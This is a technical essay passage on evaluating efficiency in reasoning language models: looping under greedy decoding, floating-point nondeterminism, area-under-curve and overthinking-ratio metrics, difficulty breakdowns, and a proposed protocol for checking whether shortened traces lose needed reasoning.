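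Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, can also make a model repeat the same text endlessly. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on AIME problems and found that all of them sometimes looped this way at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B did so in 30% of its greedy responses. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. A looping response usually runs to the token cap and gets the answer wrong. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, one loop among 30 questions raises the average length by up to 1,100 tokens. Training that only stops the looping can therefore appear to greatly improve both accuracy and efficiency, but the gain may vanish at a normal temperature.

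Greedy results aren't fully repeatable either. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models greedily on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Computers round each sum slightly, and different set-ups add the numbers in different orders. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the trace then changes too. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across set-ups. That is about the size of the ten-point gain that Shen and colleagues reported for DAST on this benchmark from one greedy run.

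The paper also reports length differences of up to 9,000 tokens. This figure is the standard deviation for a single question, averaged over the benchmark. If the questions vary independently, the benchmark's mean length would vary by only about 1,700 tokens. Both kinds of variation disappeared for this model on AIME with 32-bit arithmetic. The paper recommends either a single greedy run with 32-bit arithmetic or, with enough computing power, many runs at a normal temperature.

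### One curve instead of two numbers

Since accuracy depends on the token limit, researchers can plot it for every limit. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, define overthinking-adjusted accuracy at limit t as the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens. They summarise the curve by the area under it up to a maximum t_max. The area simplifies to

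$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \,\max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\ell_i}{t_{\max}}\Big),$$

where c_i is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_i is its number of thinking tokens. With t_max at 1,000, a correct answer scores 0.8 if it took 200 tokens and 0.1 if it took 900. A wrong answer scores nothing, and neither does a correct one that took 1,000 tokens or more.

The choice of t_max therefore determines how much each thinking token lowers the area. A very large value makes the area almost equal to plain accuracy, while a small one rewards little besides brevity. Aggarwal and colleagues use 1,000 tokens on deliberately easy questions. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of these correctly, but it used an average of 1,588 thinking tokens, which reduced its area to 16.3%. With reasoning off, it scored 95.8%.

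To penalise underthinking as well, they combine this area with accuracy on hard problems, where token use isn't penalised. They use the F₁ score, which is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum and is usually close to the lower one. None of the 33 models they tested did well on both parts, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored 71.1%. Opposite faults can produce similar combined scores, though. Qwen3-8B scored 24.3% with reasoning on, because it overthought easy questions, and 24.5% with reasoning off, because it solved only 14% of the hard ones.

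Combined scores also need checking against the accuracy and length figures behind them. By definition the area can't exceed plain accuracy, but *Correct, Concise and Complete* lists an average area of 76.6 for a model whose average accuracy is 68.7%. The paper must have scaled the scores in a way its formula doesn't show. For one 7B model, accuracy rose slightly and length fell by 26%, yet the area fell from 62.1 to 59.7.

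LoCo's figures are consistent with the definition, and one can separate the contributions of length and accuracy. On AIME 2024, its area rose from 40.3% to 46.8%. Dividing each area by its accuracy shows that correct answers left about 79% of the maximum budget unused before training and 86% after. If accuracy had stayed the same, the area would have reached only about 43.9%. Nearly half the improvement comes from an accuracy gain that could be due to chance.

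### Cutting a trace at successive steps

These curves compare finished answers, so they don't show which part of a trace was unnecessary. One simple measure is how far into the trace the correct answer first appears. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this position as a share of total length and treats a higher share as better. But the share also rises if the model takes longer to find the answer.

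*Constructing Pareto Frontiers*, from October 2026, tests the traces directly. The researchers sampled 16 traces per question from six models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They divided each trace into steps of about 256 tokens, cut it after every step and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. Let L(k) be the number of tokens kept after k steps, P(k) the share of those 16 answers that are correct, and n the number of steps in the full trace. If k\* is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, then

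$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n).$$

In the invented 1,600-token trace for x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, if all 16 answers are correct after the substitution at token 450 but only 15 are correct at the end, the overthinking ratio is 72% and accuracy degradation is about 6 points.

| Model | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
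|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 |

A higher overthinking ratio did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. MATH-500 had the highest average ratio (78.8%) but lost only 1.8 points of accuracy, while graduate-level science questions had a ratio of 61.4% and lost 17 points. Two traces from one model for the same question differed in their ratio by 20 percentage points on average, so a fixed length for each question would fit many traces badly.

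These figures probably overstate the problem. The reference point is the best of many noisy measurements, so it will often be a lucky one. With only four answers per cut, the average ratio would have been 74.7% and the degradation 11.1 points. Both were still falling between 12 and 16 answers, so more answers would probably lower them further.

The definition also has a flaw on hard questions. If a model answers wrongly at every cut, the accuracy curve is flat at zero and its earliest maximum is at the start. The trace then counts as 100% overthinking, even if the model was approaching a solution and stopped too soon.

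The researchers also worked out how much an ideal stopping rule could save. Stopping each trace at its best point would match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the tokens, while choosing one limit per question would take 35.0%. These figures are theoretical bounds because finding the best stopping points requires the answer key. The three published stopping methods that the researchers adapted all fell short of them.

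### Difficulty, other subjects and reasoning steps

An average can hide losses on hard questions, so several papers report results for each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. *ConPress* (2026) found larger percentage savings on easy levels than on hard ones for two models, while accuracy stayed largely stable. Absolute token savings can suggest the opposite pattern. *ExpThink* (2026) saved about 4,740 tokens per answer on the hardest level and 1,767 on the easiest, although the paper describes the easy problems as more aggressively compressed. Each level has only 100 questions on average, so at 90% accuracy, a single run's result for one level has a standard error of about 3 points.

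Grouping questions by the original model's pass rate is better than grouping them by level, because the levels don't reflect what a particular model finds hard. In *To Think or Not to Think*, accuracy on easy questions stayed high at nearly every length, so a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions would show little harm even from severe shortening. Researchers should use separate samples to group the questions and to measure baseline accuracy. Otherwise, the trained model will seem to have improved on questions that the original model failed 16 times by bad luck.

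Tests in other subjects show whether a model has learned more than how to write shorter mathematics. *Correct, Concise and Complete* uses only mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and penalises text after the first correct answer. The stronger of its two versions shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 50% on MATH-500 and 45% on commonsense questions, but by only 8% on programming and 14% on long documents. Accuracy on those last two fell by less than two points, though the programming set had only 55 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 1.8 points.

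Step counts add some information about structure, but they can move in the opposite direction from token counts. When Pan and colleagues trained a 7B model with Kimi k1.5's recipe, its correct AIME 2024 answers became 16% shorter in tokens but had 21% more steps. Fewer steps can also come with lower accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, the same model used the fewest steps of all the versions tested and solved far fewer problems.

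Judging whether a step is redundant requires looking at what it contributes. Pan and colleagues gave three judge models at most three steps on either side of the one being labelled, so the models could miss a check that repeats work from 50 steps earlier. *Correct, Concise and Complete* counts how many times a trace reaches the correct answer, which detects repeats that are far apart but not wasted work before the first solution.

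### A protocol for telling waste from needed reasoning

No single measure can show whether a set of pairs removed waste, but a few together could:

1. Collect several hundred held-out questions, including some on science and programming. Sample the original model 16 times on each and group the questions by pass rate. At least 200 should be ones it solves only sometimes.
2. Run the original and trained models 16 new times per question at the same normal temperature, with a cap that almost no answers reach. For 200 questions with pass rates near 50%, the sampling error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.3 points. With 30 questions it would be 3.2.
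3. For each group, report accuracy, length over all answers and length on questions both models solve. Record confidence too, since calibration can worsen while accuracy holds.
4. Cut both models' traces at successive steps. Report the number of tokens before and after the reference point separately, and leave out traces that are wrong at every cut.
5. Force the original model to answer at the lengths where the trained model stopped, as Lorup did. If it does just as well, the trained model may have learned only to stop earlier.
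6. Reopen the trained model's finished traces and have the original model continue them for a few thousand tokens. Count the wrong answers this corrects and the right answers it spoils.
7. Repeat the training with a second random seed, and with control pairs that save as many tokens but cut traces at random points.

If training on the pairs taught the model to cut unnecessary reasoning, most of the reduction in length will come after the reference point, accuracy will hold on the questions the original model solved only some of the time, and having the original model continue the traces will correct few answers. If the training cut reasoning the model needed, accuracy will fall on those questions and recover when the original model continues the traces.
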